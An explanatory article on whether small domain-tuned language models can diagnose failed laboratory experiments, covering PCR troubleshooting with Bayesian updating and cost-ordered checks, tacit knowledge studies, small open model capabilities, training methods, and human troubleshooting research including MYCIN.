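# Whether small domain-tuned models can troubleshoot failed experiments

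## How failed experiments are diagnosed and what a small specialist model is

In laboratory work, troubleshooting means finding the cause of a failed experiment and a change that makes the experiment work. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can help when a researcher describes the failure, attaches a photograph and asks what went wrong. The obvious choice is a generalist, a very large commercial model trained on all subjects that runs in its maker's data centre. The alternative is a specialist, a small model of roughly 30 billion parameters or fewer that has been trained further on one field's data and runs on one or a few ordinary graphics cards. People disagree about whether the small specialist can do the job. Troubleshooting may depend mostly on knowing one field's procedures and the ways they go wrong, which further training could supply. But it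 may instead depend on broad reasoning, image reading and a long exchange with the researcher, where the largest models are strongest.

Laboratories are interested in small models because they would like a cheap assistant on their own premises. When Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model of about 30 billion parameters, in August 2026, Hugging Face (2026), which hosts many openly released models, recommended running it locally for privacy and lower cost. The chipmaker NVIDIA adds that it works without cloud infrastructure or a network connection. These are advantages for groups that have unpublished sequences or patient samples, or that want to keep their instruments off the internet.

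People who assess the risks of openly released models are also asking. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers set by training), anyone can copy the model, run it unsupervised and train it further, and the developer cannot take it back. *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) reports that Google's Gemma family had passed one billion downloads by August 2026, though one user can account for many downloads. Risk assessors care about troubleshooting because exam questions don't test it. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention group, argues in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that practical laboratory work depends on interpreting ambiguous results, often by eye, and deciding what to do next. In its account, both require tacit knowledge, which people pick up in lab meetings and hallway conversations and seldom write down. If a small open model can supply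 that knowledge, controls on access to the largest commercial models address only part of the risk.

### From a blank gel to a list of causes

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA, is a good example of diagnosis because almost every biology laboratory runs it and everyone who runs it has seen it fail. The worker mixes the DNA sample (the template) with two short pieces of DNA that mark the ends of the stretch (the primers), the chemical building blocks of DNA, and a copying enzyme. The worker then puts the mixture in a thermal cycler, a machine that repeats a series of temperature changes. Heat separates the two DNA strands, the primers bind at a lower "annealing" temperature, and the enzyme copies the stretch. Afterwards, the worker uses an electric current to pull the product through a slab of gel, stains the gel and looks for a bright band at the expected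 length. To judge the length, the worker compares the band with a ladder, a mixture of fragments of known lengths, in a neighbouring lane.

Diagnosing a failed experiment starts with noticing the failure. A gel lane with no band is easy to notice, a faint band that is slightly too short is harder, and a plausible but wrong number may go unnoticed for months. How a failure looks is also evidence of its cause. *Protocol for marker-free genome editing in Saccharomyces cerevisiae using universal donor templates*, a published procedure for editing yeast genes, includes a troubleshooting entry that attributes missing bands mostly to too much or too little template and to absent or expired ingredients. It attributes smeared bands to a wrong annealing temperature or mismatched primers, so someone who reports a smear as "no band" will start by checking the wrong causes.

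Next the worker lists possible causes. Many published protocols include a troubleshooting table, but the tables differ. The yeast protocol lists template, temperature, primers and reagents. *Bump-and-hole engineering of human polypeptide N-acetylgalactosamine transferases to dissect their protein substrates*, a protein chemistry protocol, includes advice on PCR problems that also covers the length of the heating and copying stages, the number of cycles, and templates whose strands bind too tightly. Four causes are enough for the worked example: a bad template, a wrong annealing temperature, a dead enzyme, and a fault in the staining.

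A list of possible causes is not much use until each cause comes with a prediction. If the stain failed, the ladder should be invisible too, because the same stain colours the ladder and the samples. If the enzyme is inactive, every reaction made from that tube should fail, including one that has always worked. If the annealing temperature is wrong, a reaction whose primers bind well at that temperature should still work. Working out these predictions takes knowledge of mechanism, so a person who understands PCR can do it better than one who has only memorised a troubleshooting table.

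The worker then uses these predictions to choose a discriminating test, an experiment whose result would differ depending on which suspected cause is the true one. Looking at the ladder is such a test, and it takes no extra lab work. Another is the positive control, a second reaction that ought to work. Which causes a control can separate depends on how the worker sets it up. *Dietary DNA Metabarcoding From Animal Fecal Samples* advises settling the PCR conditions on good samples before relying on the control. If the control then amplifies, the likely causes are a degraded sample or substances in it that block the reaction; if it fails, they are pipetting mistakes, missing reagents, cycler settings or the gel. But if the worker runs the control before settling the annealing temperature, and the control has its own primers that tolerate the temperature in use, its success doesn't show that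 the temperature suits the sample's primers.

The last three steps are to update the list based on the result, make a repair, and confirm it. People often skip confirmation. If a band appears after the worker changes the template, enzyme and temperature together, the experiment can work, but the cause of the failure is still unknown. To confirm a diagnosis, the worker changes one thing and checks that the band returns, then ideally restores the old condition and checks that the band disappears again.

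### Updating on a test result

Bayes' rule, the basic theorem for revising probabilities, gives the size of the update. Write $P(C_i)$ for the probability of cause $i$ before the test (the prior), and $P(E \mid C_i)$ for the probability of seeing result $E$ if cause $i$ is the true one (the likelihood). Then

$$P(C_i \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid C_i)\,P(C_i)}{\sum_j P(E \mid C_j)\,P(C_j)}$$

The worker multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the total, so that the new probabilities again add up to one.

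Suppose experience in this laboratory suggests priors of 0.40 for a bad template, 0.30 for a wrong annealing temperature, 0.20 for a dead enzyme and 0.10 for a staining fault. The ladder is visible, which has a likelihood of 0.05 under a staining fault (a patchy stain might still show it) and 1 under the other causes. Multiplying the priors by these likelihoods gives 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.005, which total 0.905. The positive control, which uses a proven template and primers that work at the temperature in use, then gives a clear band. This result has a likelihood of 0.95 if the template or the temperature is at fault and 0.05 if the enzyme or the stain is.

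| Cause | Prior | After the visible ladder | After the working control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad template | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Wrong annealing temperature | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Dead enzyme | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.015 |
| Staining fault | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.0004 |

Two quick observations have nearly ruled out two causes but haven't helped distinguish between the remaining two, the template and the temperature. The odds of template against temperature are still four to three, as they were at the start, because both observations were equally likely under either cause. An assistant that kept proposing controls of this kind would sound diligent but make no further progress. A more useful test would be to run the suspect template with different primers that are known to work and that target a gene found in every sample of this kind. A band would point to the temperature as the cause, and a blank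 lane would point to the template.

### What to check first

The best check to run next depends on its cost as well as the probability of each cause. In the 1990s, a group at Microsoft Research developed a decision theory for making this choice with broken machines. *Troubleshooting under Uncertainty* (Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse, 1994) applied the method to printing problems, photocopier feeders, automobiles and gas turbines. In 1995, the three published a rule for ordering the checks, which is to start with the cause that has the highest probability per unit of cost.

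Breese and Heckerman (1996), in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, restate the rule along with its derivation. Let $p_i$ be the probability that part $i$ is at fault, $C_i^o$ the cost of inspecting it and $C_i^r$ the cost of repairing it. If the troubleshooter goes through the parts in the order 1 to $n$, the expected cost is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\left(C_i^r + \sum_{j=1}^{i} C_j^o\right)$$

If part $i$ is faulty, the total cost is that of every inspection through part $i$ plus one repair, and the formula weights each of these totals by its probability. The repair terms add up to the same amount in any order, so only the inspection terms affect which order is best. For two adjacent parts, $a$ and $b$, inspecting $a$ first avoids the inspection of $b$ whenever $a$ is faulty, an expected saving of $p_a C_b^o$. Inspecting $b$ first saves $p_b C_a^o$. So $a$ should come first when $p_a C_b^o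 > p_b C_a^o$, which is the same as $p_a/C_a^o > p_b/C_b^o$. Repeating this comparison and swapping parts where needed sorts the whole list by that ratio, highest first. If a part can be replaced but not inspected, its replacement cost is used as the inspection cost and its repair cost is set to zero.

Both remaining causes in the PCR example are of this kind. Preparing and running a fresh template takes, say, three hours, and testing the annealing temperature takes two. To test the temperature, the worker runs a gradient, a single run in which each column of tubes gets a different annealing temperature. If a band appears in any column, the worker has both found the fault and fixed it. The template scores 0.56 divided by 3, or 0.19 per hour, and the temperature scores 0.42 divided by 2, or 0.21. The gradient therefore comes first, even though it tests the less likely cause.

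Running the gradient first takes 3.73 hours on average and checking the template first takes 3.87, a difference of about eight minutes. Checking the template first would be faster if the gradient took longer than two and a quarter hours, or if the prior probability of a wrong temperature were 0.25 instead of 0.30. Someone who trusts the yeast protocol could easily set that prior even lower, because the protocol links a wrong temperature more with smears than with blank lanes. In a case like this, an assistant that got the order wrong would do little harm. The time each check takes largely determines the order when those times differ by a factor of ten or a hundred, as when one possible cause can be ruled out at a glance and another takes a month of growing cells.

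The rule gives the cheapest order only under assumptions, and Breese and Heckerman list them:

- One observation defines success or failure, and the device is failing at the start.
- Exactly one part is at fault.
- The troubleshooter can inspect each part without ambiguity, or else replace it.
- The cost of each check does not depend on what came before.
- The troubleshooter makes no other observations along the way.

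Most of these assumptions hold poorly in laboratory work. If the template is half degraded and the temperature is also a little off, fixing either one alone fails and wrongly suggests that it was not a cause. Results are noisy, so one blank gradient does not fully rule out the temperature. Checks can also share time. The worker could prepare fresh template and run it across the gradient in a single experiment. If that still takes about three hours, it is faster than the 3.73 hours of the best one-at-a-time order, and it also handles the double fault. It even separates the causes to some extent, since a band at the original temperature points to the old template, and a band only at other temperatures points to the temperature. Experienced people combine checks like this without any theory, but the ordering rule cannot produce the combination because it only sorts checks that somebody has already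 defined.

Breese and Heckerman relax the last assumption themselves. To decide whether an extra test is worth making, they add its cost to the expected repair cost after each possible result, weighted by how likely that result is, and compare the sum with the expected cost of going straight to repairs. In the gel example, if trying a new tube of enzyme takes two hours and restaining the gel takes half an hour, going straight to repairs after checking the ladder takes about 4.46 hours on average. Knowing the positive control's result first reduces this to about 3.48 hours, a saving of a little under one hour before counting the time to run the control. A separate two-hour run would therefore lose time, but adding the control as one more tube in the original run takes only a few minutes of pipetting. This is a good argument for including a control every time instead of waiting for a failure.

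Finding the best complete plan is computationally intractable even for machines with known parts, so Breese and Heckerman choose only the next step, then update and choose again. A repair changes the system, so observations made before it may no longer hold. To handle this, they model the system twice, before and after the action, and link the two copies through the mechanisms that the action doesn't affect. At the bench, a control that worked on Monday is evidence that the enzyme still works on Thursday only if the tube stayed cold in between. A person or model running the diagnosis therefore has to keep track of both what each test showed and which findings still hold.

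### When the true cause is not on the list

The arithmetic so far assumes a closed fault list, meaning that all possible causes are known in advance. This is nearly true for a photocopier feeder, because engineers designed it and can list its parts. Laboratory samples aren't designed this way, so the list is often open, and someone has to think of a cause before anyone can estimate how likely it is.

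Suppose the blank gel had a fifth cause that was not on the list: the sample contains a substance that inhibits the enzyme, and a fresh template from the same extraction contains it too. The ladder is visible and the control works, as before. The worker runs the gradient, then tries the fresh template, and the gel stays blank both times. If each failed repair completely rules out its cause, only two listed causes remain, and Bayes' rule gives the dead enzyme a probability of 0.98, even though the working control had almost ruled it out. The rule is sound, but its final division makes the probabilities of the listed causes add up to 1, however badly those causes fit the evidence.

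Under the four-cause list, the chance of the whole run of results (ladder visible, control working, both repairs failing) is about 1 in 100. The division removes this number, but an attentive troubleshooter would take such an unlikely run as a reason to doubt the list. A formal remedy is to reserve some probability for "something else". If it starts at 0.05, with the other priors shrunk to make room, and the control would work half the time under an unknown cause, its probability rises to 0.72 after the same four results. That is a much better answer than a dead enzyme, but it still does not tell the worker what to do.

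Breese and Heckerman include an entry of this kind, a single "all other" fault, which can always be repaired by a service call at a fixed price. A research laboratory has no such service, and the nearest equivalent is asking an experienced colleague. In SecureBio's account, people ask for this help by showing photographs of gels or cells, sharing the notebook, and describing the next steps they are considering. The colleague may say that samples of this type often carry inhibitors, which adds a fifth possible cause to the list. The metabarcoding protocol describes a test to distinguish this cause from the others, in which the control DNA is added to the sample and the two are run together. If the mixture fails, something in the sample is blocking the reaction, and the remedies are further purification, less template, or an additive that counters the inhibitor.

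The researcher who wrote that protocol works with faeces and routinely suspects inhibitors when a gel is blank. The same blank gel is an open problem for someone who has only amplified clean laboratory DNA. Whether the list of possible causes is closed therefore depends on the knowledge of the person who writes it as well as on the experiment, and the dispute over small specialist models is largely about this. Training on one field's failures can turn many open problems into closed ones, but it helps less with causes outside the field, such as a fault in the building's power supply or a bug in the analysis script.

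### Model size and methods of training

A language model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Size determines what hardware can run the model. At the usual precision of two bytes per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters needs about 60 gigabytes of memory. Rounding each parameter to four bits, called quantisation, reduces that to about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a good home graphics card. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) reports that a text model with 1.7 billion parameters needs about one gigabyte after the same rounding.

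A model's total parameter count can overstate how much computation it needs. In a mixture-of-experts model, only a few of many parallel sub-networks work on each piece of text. Google DeepMind's model card for the Gemma 4 family describes one such model, which has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion at a time and runs almost as fast as a 4-billion-parameter model. The machine must still hold all 25.2 billion in memory. The smallest Gemma 4 has 5.1 billion parameters but only 2.3 billion "effective" ones, because the rest are in large lookup tables that take hardly any computation.

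Specialist models can be large, and most small models are generalists. Further training turns a general model into a specialist, and the training methods differ in what the developer has to supply.

A model first learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous general collection of text. *Continued pre-training* repeats this exercise on text from one field, such as biology papers and protocols. The developer needs plenty of text but no questions or answers.

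In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects prompts paired with the answers the model should give, then trains the model to make those answers more probable. For troubleshooting, the pairs could be descriptions of failed experiments and their diagnoses. Good pairs are scarce because laboratories record most of their failures in notebooks and don't publish them.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rewards the good ones, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. This works best where a computer can do the scoring. A computer can check a multiple-choice diagnosis instantly, but testing a proposed repair takes someone an afternoon at the bench.

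*Low-rank adapters* reduce the computing resources needed for the training. The developer freezes the original parameters and learns a small correction to each large table of numbers, written as the product of two thin tables. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table and a correction of rank 16, the developer trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, so a single graphics card is often enough.

In *distillation*, a small model learns from a larger model's answers or written reasoning. According to NVIDIA, Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from a larger model called Muse Spark. Distillation makes the contrast between small and large models less clear, since a good small model may owe much of its skill to a larger one.

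Developers usually combine several of these methods. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 100 specialists, most of them from general models with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. They used continued pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in turn, and found that the effects of these stages do not simply add up. They also connected the language models to existing models of DNA, RNA and protein data, so a specialist could take in a sequence directly as well as a description of it.

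Fesser and colleagues trained their specialist model to trace how a genetic variant leads to a disease, to pick drug targets and to predict what a protein does. CellGemma, an open model built on Gemma 4, predicts how cells respond to drugs, as Razzaq (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*. Neither of these biology models has troubleshooting as its task. A model's training can cover proteins in depth but include almost nothing about why a protein preparation fails, so success on a field's prediction tasks is weak evidence that a model can diagnose failed experiments in that field.

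### What small open models take in

As of December 2026, most of the leading small open models accept images, and many can take in a book's worth of text at once. A model's context length is the amount of material it can process at one time, measured in tokens (pieces of words, each about three quarters of an English word). A context of 128,000 tokens holds a protocol, its supplements and many months of notebook entries. Arguments about troubleshooting are sometimes still based on the small models of a few years ago, which accepted only text and had short contexts.

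Alibaba's models show how fast this has moved. In August the company released Qwen3.8-27B, which handles images and video and, after quantisation, runs on a home graphics card, as the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *刚刚，阿里Qwen3.8-27B开源！家用显卡可跑，能看图看视频* (2026). A successor for local use, with a context of more than a million tokens, followed on 4 December, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). It is slightly over the 30-billion line, with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists it on Hugging Face at 57 billion in total, and the difference presumably comes from the extra lookup tables that TechNode mentions. One exception to the trend is Olmicro, a family that the Allen Institute for AI released at the end of November for research on how models learn. It consists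 of plain language models with a context of at most 64,000 tokens, according to Local Model Watch's *Ai2、小型ハイブリッドモデル群Olmicroをオープン公開* (2026).

| Model | Parameters | Input | Context (tokens) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmicro (five sizes) | 0.275 to 2.7 billion | text | up to 64,000 | Local Model Watch |
| LFM3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | text; separate vision and audio models of similar size | 256,000 | Liquid AI |
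| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.3 billion effective, 5.1 in all | text, images, audio | 128,000 | Google DeepMind |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.5 billion effective, 8 in all | text, images, audio | 128,000 | Google DeepMind |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | text, images, audio | 256,000 | Google DeepMind |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 25.2 billion, 3.8 active | text, images | 256,000 | Google DeepMind |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | text, images, video | 262,000, extendable to 1 million | 智东西 |
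| Muse Glimmer | 29.6 billion | text, images | at least 131,000 | NVIDIA |
| Gemma 4 31B | 30.7 billion | text, images | 256,000 | Google DeepMind |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 billion, about 3 active | text, images, video | over 1 million | TechNode |

These figures are capacities, and a model may accept more text than it can use well. Google DeepMind's card includes a test in which the model has to find a particular item among eight similar ones placed in about 128,000 tokens of text. The 31B model scores 66.4%, the 26B and 12B models about 44%, and the two smallest 25.4% and 19.1%, although by specification all five can take in the whole text. A troubleshooter does something similar when looking for the right run in a notebook with eight versions of the same PCR. On MMMU Pro, a set of college-level questions about pictures, scores fall from 76.9% for the largest model to 44.2% for the smallest.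 But the smaller sizes are improving quickly. The E4B model, with 4.5 billion effective parameters, scores 52.6% on MMMU Pro, ahead of the 49.7% Google DeepMind reports for the previous generation's 27-billion-parameter model, which it ran without step-by-step reasoning.

Images also use up context that text could occupy. Gemma 4 users can choose how many tokens represent each picture, from 70 to 1,120, and Google DeepMind advises higher settings for small print and other fine detail. That presumably includes faint bands on a gel, so a low setting could erase a band before the model processes the picture, and the laboratory could wrongly blame the model for missing it. At the highest setting, 100 gel photographs take up 112,000 tokens, most of the context of the two smallest Gemma models. Muse Glimmer allows up to 4,096 tokens per image, and at that setting 32 photographs would fill a context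 of 131,072 tokens, leaving no room for the protocol.

A long context also takes memory, which matters more on a local machine than in a data centre. In a standard design, every layer stores data about every earlier token, so memory use grows with the text. Several recent small models avoid part of this growth. In Olmicro, four out of five layers store a fixed-size summary instead. Even at the full 65,536 tokens, the stored data in the 2.7-billion-parameter version takes less memory than the model's parameters. Qwen4-35B-A3B combines two methods to save memory.

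## The case that troubleshooting needs a broad model

The leading small open models can process photographs and long notebooks, so the case for a large generalist now rests mostly on what it knows and how well it reasons. SecureBio bases that case on its Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions that virologists wrote from problems in their own laboratories. The best large models outscored most of the virologists who took it. SecureBio's explanation is that these models have absorbed "the equivalent of conversations with hundreds of specialists" from details scattered across papers, online forums and patents. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary on the same test, treats the result as part of a general trend of models improving in every science.

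The case for breadth consists of four arguments:

1. The list of possible causes is often open, and some causes come from outside the field, such as impure water, chemicals leaching out of plastic tubes, a drifting instrument or a statistical mistake. A model can only suggest causes it knows about. It therefore has to know about many fields.
2. Published protocols describe procedures that worked. A specialist that learns from them sees few failures, so it needs wider reading to learn how things go wrong.
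3. Results often arrive as images and odd instrument readings. A model trained on a field's text knows only other people's descriptions of them. Troubleshooting therefore needs a model that can interpret the results directly.
4. A new test makes sense only in the light of earlier attempts. Using those attempts means remembering a long history and reasoning about it. If large models do this better, troubleshooting needs a large model.

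Only the arguments about outside causes and unpublished failures concern breadth of knowledge. Interpreting images requires image input and practice in reading them, and following a long history requires memory and reasoning. A small model could have all of these capabilities with little knowledge outside its field.

SecureBio's results partly separate knowledge from reasoning. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, beat the median expert before the first models trained to reason at length appeared that autumn. Much of its success probably came from knowledge. But this doesn't show that the knowledge had to come from many fields, because large generalists differ from small specialists in size as well as breadth. To isolate the effect of breadth, someone would have to train two models of the same size by the same method, one on general text and one on text from the field.

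### Causes from outside the field

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent six years analysing scientists' conversations at leading North American universities. More than half of the experiments in his recordings gave unexpected results, according to Times Higher Education. Dunbar also noticed that laboratories differed. In a passage quoted in the blog post *How real science labs work* (2014), he says that groups whose members had similar backgrounds responded to problems by changing the temperature, the chemical concentrations and so on to make things work. His explanation is that useful analogies come from different pools of knowledge, and a group of similar people has no more to draw on than one person.

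A narrow specialist model might fail in the same way, suggesting one annealing temperature after another for a blank gel when the problem is the water. But Dunbar worked with molecular biologists, and even in a varied group of them, most people were probably trained in some kind of biology. His observation is better evidence for variety within and around a field than for a model trained on every subject.

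The TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, is a clearer example of a failure with a cause from outside the field. In 1971, the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building one. He recalls in a *Physics Today* Q&A that people who worked from articles built something that looked like a laser but wouldn't lase. The cause was inductance, a wire's tendency to resist sudden changes in current. A builder who had only a circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long. Anyone who had visited a working laser had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode.

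*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) quotes one of the laser's developers, who compared this kind of know-how to "the black art that goes into building radar transmitters". A model trained only on laser papers would have missed such know-how. But the builders were physicists who had surely studied inductance, which is in every introductory electronics textbook, and they still did not realise that it mattered here. A researcher at the Canadian laboratory that invented the laser told Collins that he recognised the importance of another group's transformer inductance only because of his previous experience.

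The argument about outside causes is therefore strong against a model trained only on its own field, but much weaker against the usual small specialist, which starts as a general model already trained on plenty of textbook physics and chemistry. The argument is stronger for rare facts, such as which brand of tube releases a chemical that interferes with a particular enzyme, because a small model has less room to store facts that appeared only once or twice in its training data, though it could look some of them up.

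### What protocols leave out

None of the people Collins spoke to in the 1970s had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. They succeeded through visits, phone calls and staff who moved between laboratories. A member of the laboratory that invented the laser told Collins that an article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it.

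Written instructions could also mislead by making an unimportant detail seem important. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise, which another group found impossible. A second British laboratory filed the shape roughly from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that better cooperation could have saved about six months and £2,000.

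The missing ingredient was tacit knowledge, which Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, defines as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on through personal contact but that nobody has put, or can put, into formulae, diagrams or words. He distinguishes five kinds. The last column of the table goes beyond his paper, which he wrote long before chatbots.

| Kind | Why it stays unwritten | Could a model learn it from text? |
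|---|---|---|
| Concealed | People keep it secret, or the journal has no space | Often, if someone else describes it in a thesis or a forum |
| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't realise that the learner needs telling, and the learner doesn't know what to ask | Sometimes, if other people mention the detail |
| Ostensive | It takes showing or pointing; words and photographs fail | Probably not |
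| Unrecognised | The expert does it without knowing that it matters | Only after someone notices it |
| Uncognisable | People do it without knowing how, as when they speak their native language | In the case of language, yes |

Collins's example is a measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal. For about 20 years, a Moscow group had reported very slow decay that nobody in the West could reproduce. Researchers in Glasgow invited one of the Russians to work with them. The Glasgow team had been pumping air out of their apparatus for about two and a half hours before each run. He pumped for half as long, because a poorer vacuum was good enough for everything except the final measurement. He also hung the crystal from a much shorter thread, which wasted fewer set-ups. A published diagram had shown the short thread, but a reader could easily take the diagram for a simplified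 sketch.

The Glasgow group's leader said the main lesson was patience. The visitor would spend days changing the conditions by tiny amounts before he believed a disappointing result. This complicates Dunbar's contrast, since here the expert was the one who kept adjusting the conditions, and he knew which ones to adjust. In June 1999, during his second visit, the group finally obtained a result of the same order of magnitude as Moscow's.

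Training on a wide range of text could supply some of this know-how. A thesis may mention that a rough vacuum is fine for trial runs, even if no journal article does. SecureBio describes its test as measuring tacit knowledge, but its virologists wrote down both the problems and the answers. A good score therefore shows only that a model has know-how people seldom write down, not know-how they can't write down.

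Language models can learn some know-how that nobody can put into rules. Collins's example of uncognisable knowledge was forming acceptable sentences in one's native language, which models learned to do from text without a rule book. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, acknowledges "startling improvements in language handling", though he objects that the models fabricate answers as fluently as they give facts. The models had a huge written record of language to learn from, but very little text records the feel of a pipette or a clamp. A chatbot of any size can only coach someone in this bodily skill without having it. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, count the skill among the crucial elements in disputes over whether an experiment has been repeated.

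Journals publish few failed experiments, which affects large models too because they train on the same journals. Large models have an advantage because they also train on other text, including manuals, patents and forum posts by people whose experiment has just failed. A developer could collect the same material for a small domain-tuned model, so the argument for a broad model is mainly a reason not to train small models on papers and protocols alone.

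### Images and the record of earlier attempts

Of SecureBio's 322 questions, 221 include an image, so a text-only model would be missing evidence in more than two thirds of them. Small models that accept images don't necessarily need breadth to interpret them well. Judging whether a band is in the right place is a narrow skill that a model could learn from enough gels. Breadth matters more when the image contains something unexpected, such as condensation on the camera window that looks like a smear.

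The sapphire work also shows why the record of earlier attempts matters. After his first visit, the Russian researcher left a crystal in Glasgow. The group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending it, measuring each at several pressures, and never came near the Moscow figure. When they emailed him, he checked the old laboratory notebooks and found that this crystal was not as good as he had said.

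To solve this, somebody had to question a fact that everyone took as settled, and then look it up. More physics would not have helped. The ordering rule for repairs, applied to time, ranks each step by its probability of finding the fault divided by the hours it takes. Suppose the group had given a mistake about the crystal only a 1% chance, and the email took ten minutes. The email would score 0.06 per hour. Three 40-hour weeks of work on the suspension would score only about 0.008, even with a 99% chance of finding the fault, so the email should have come first.

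A model needs the history and good judgement to suggest such an email, but it doesn't need to know many sciences. Broad models can also reason badly. *Large language models and scientific discourse* (2026) describes "overshadowing" in models with broad training. A standard answer is so common in human writing that the models keep giving it even after a small change in the question has made it nonsense. A troubleshooting model with this fault would recommend fresh template for every blank gel, even when the user has mentioned that the ladder is missing too. Newer broad models may make this mistake less often, but a specialist that has learned mainly from troubleshooting tables could be especially prone to it.

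### What naval technicians needed

Studies of human troubleshooters also bear on whether field knowledge is enough. *Cognitive task analysis and innovation of training* (Schaafstal, Schraagen and van Berlo, 2000) describes a method called structured troubleshooting, designed to improve the training of novice technicians in the Dutch navy. The researchers based it on earlier research and on two observational studies of troubleshooting in its normal setting. The method combines a general strategy that doesn't depend on the equipment with a breakdown of the particular system into functions at several levels of detail. A technician can then narrow the fault down level by level instead of searching the whole machine.

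Technicians who learned this method solved twice as many malfunctions as those with traditional training, and took less time. The new training was also shorter. A later conference paper, *Structured Troubleshooting* (2002), reports that the navy could cut the traditional course by a third without loss in performance.

This is good evidence that people can study a system and still be poor at finding its faults, but weaker evidence that troubleshooting needs broad knowledge. The course taught the general strategy together with a breakdown of the system into parts, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each contributed, and the breakdown is knowledge of the equipment. The technicians also didn't study other fields. They learned to organise and use what they knew, which a small model might learn too.

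The strategy may not help much without the knowledge. *Training of systematic diagnosis*, another study of naval maintenance technicians, found that novices had trouble recalling the relevant facts at the right moment and lost track of where they were in a diagnosis. Researchers built a computer system to guide them, but its strategic support was not effective, possibly because the novices lacked basic troubleshooting skills. A small model given a good checklist could have the same problem.

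A third Dutch study gives even more weight to knowledge of the system. *Individual differences and the effects of an information aid* gave unfamiliar faults to naval engineers who worked in frigate control centres. The number of faults they solved correlated at 0.85 with their knowledge of the system, which statistically accounted for about 72% of the variance in success. In a second experiment, a simple help facility that filled gaps in this knowledge raised correct solutions from 62% to 89%. The paper uses these results to dispute Morris and Rouse's earlier conclusion that training in diagnostic procedures works better than teaching the theory behind a system.

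These results favour a well-informed specialist, at least for machines that engineers designed and documented. Such a help facility is harder to build for cells or enzymes, because nobody has a complete list of their parts. The engineers' level of formal education also affected how many faults they solved. That result favours breadth, because it is what one would expect if general schooling helps with unfamiliar problems.

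A training designer argues in *A Technician's Perspective* that teaching troubleshooting as a set of procedures can stop learners from ever acquiring an expert's knowledge and reasoning. People and language models learn differently, but a model trained only on pairs of symptoms and fixes might not be able to handle a symptom that isn't in those pairs.

### Experts are specialists too

One objection is that the best human troubleshooters are specialists, so a narrow model should be able to troubleshoot too. A laboratory with a stubborn PCR problem looks for someone who has run PCR for 15 years, and that person doesn't need to know about unrelated fields.

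Experts know more than their job titles suggest. A virologist has also studied chemistry, physics and statistics, and has a lifetime of common sense. She knows that labels fall off, that freezers can warm up during a power cut, and that a colleague who finishes a bottle may refill it with something slightly different. These facts are outside virology, and protocols rarely mention them.

Experts also depend on one another. As a PhD student, SecureBio's researcher consulted colleagues who had worked with variations of one technique for between two and twenty years. Virologists who took the test alone averaged only 22.1% on questions chosen to match their expertise. SecureBio concludes that single experts are surprisingly poor at identifying the answer a group of experts would agree on. Some of the shortfall may come from errors in the official answers, since SecureBio also found a few that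 models consistently disagreed with.

SecureBio's low figure for individuals is a good reason to consult many people, but most of the colleagues in its account work in the same field. A small model trained on the writing of hundreds of virologists could also draw on many of their experiences. It would also have had general training before its specialist training, and its value as a troubleshooter depends partly on how much of that general knowledge it retains.

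## The case that domain data is enough

The opposite view is that a model needs little more than good knowledge of a field's procedures and failures to troubleshoot in it. The idea is older than language models. In the 1970s, the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum worked on expert systems, which *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes as programs that solve problems by applying substantial knowledge of specific areas. Many earlier researchers had looked for general methods of reasoning that would work on any subject. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), Feigenbaum argued that a program performs well mainly because of its specialist knowledge, and much less because of its method of inference. This became known as the knowledge principle.

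### MYCIN and the knowledge principle

The best-known example was MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. Its developers wrote down doctors' knowledge as several hundred if-then rules, such as which bacterium to suspect given its shape, its stain and the patient's condition. The inference method was simple. MYCIN looked for rules that could identify the organism, then asked the doctor for any facts those rules needed. In a blinded comparison in 1979, outside specialists rated its treatments for ten meningitis cases at least as highly as those of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty. The developers could replace these rules with ones about lung disease without changing the inference method, which suggests that MYCIN's performance came from its rules.

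MYCIN's task was close to troubleshooting, since it had to infer a cause from symptoms and test results and then recommend a remedy. But it failed badly on cases its rules didn't cover. The computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out that it would prescribe two weeks of an antibiotic for cholera. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die long before the course ended.

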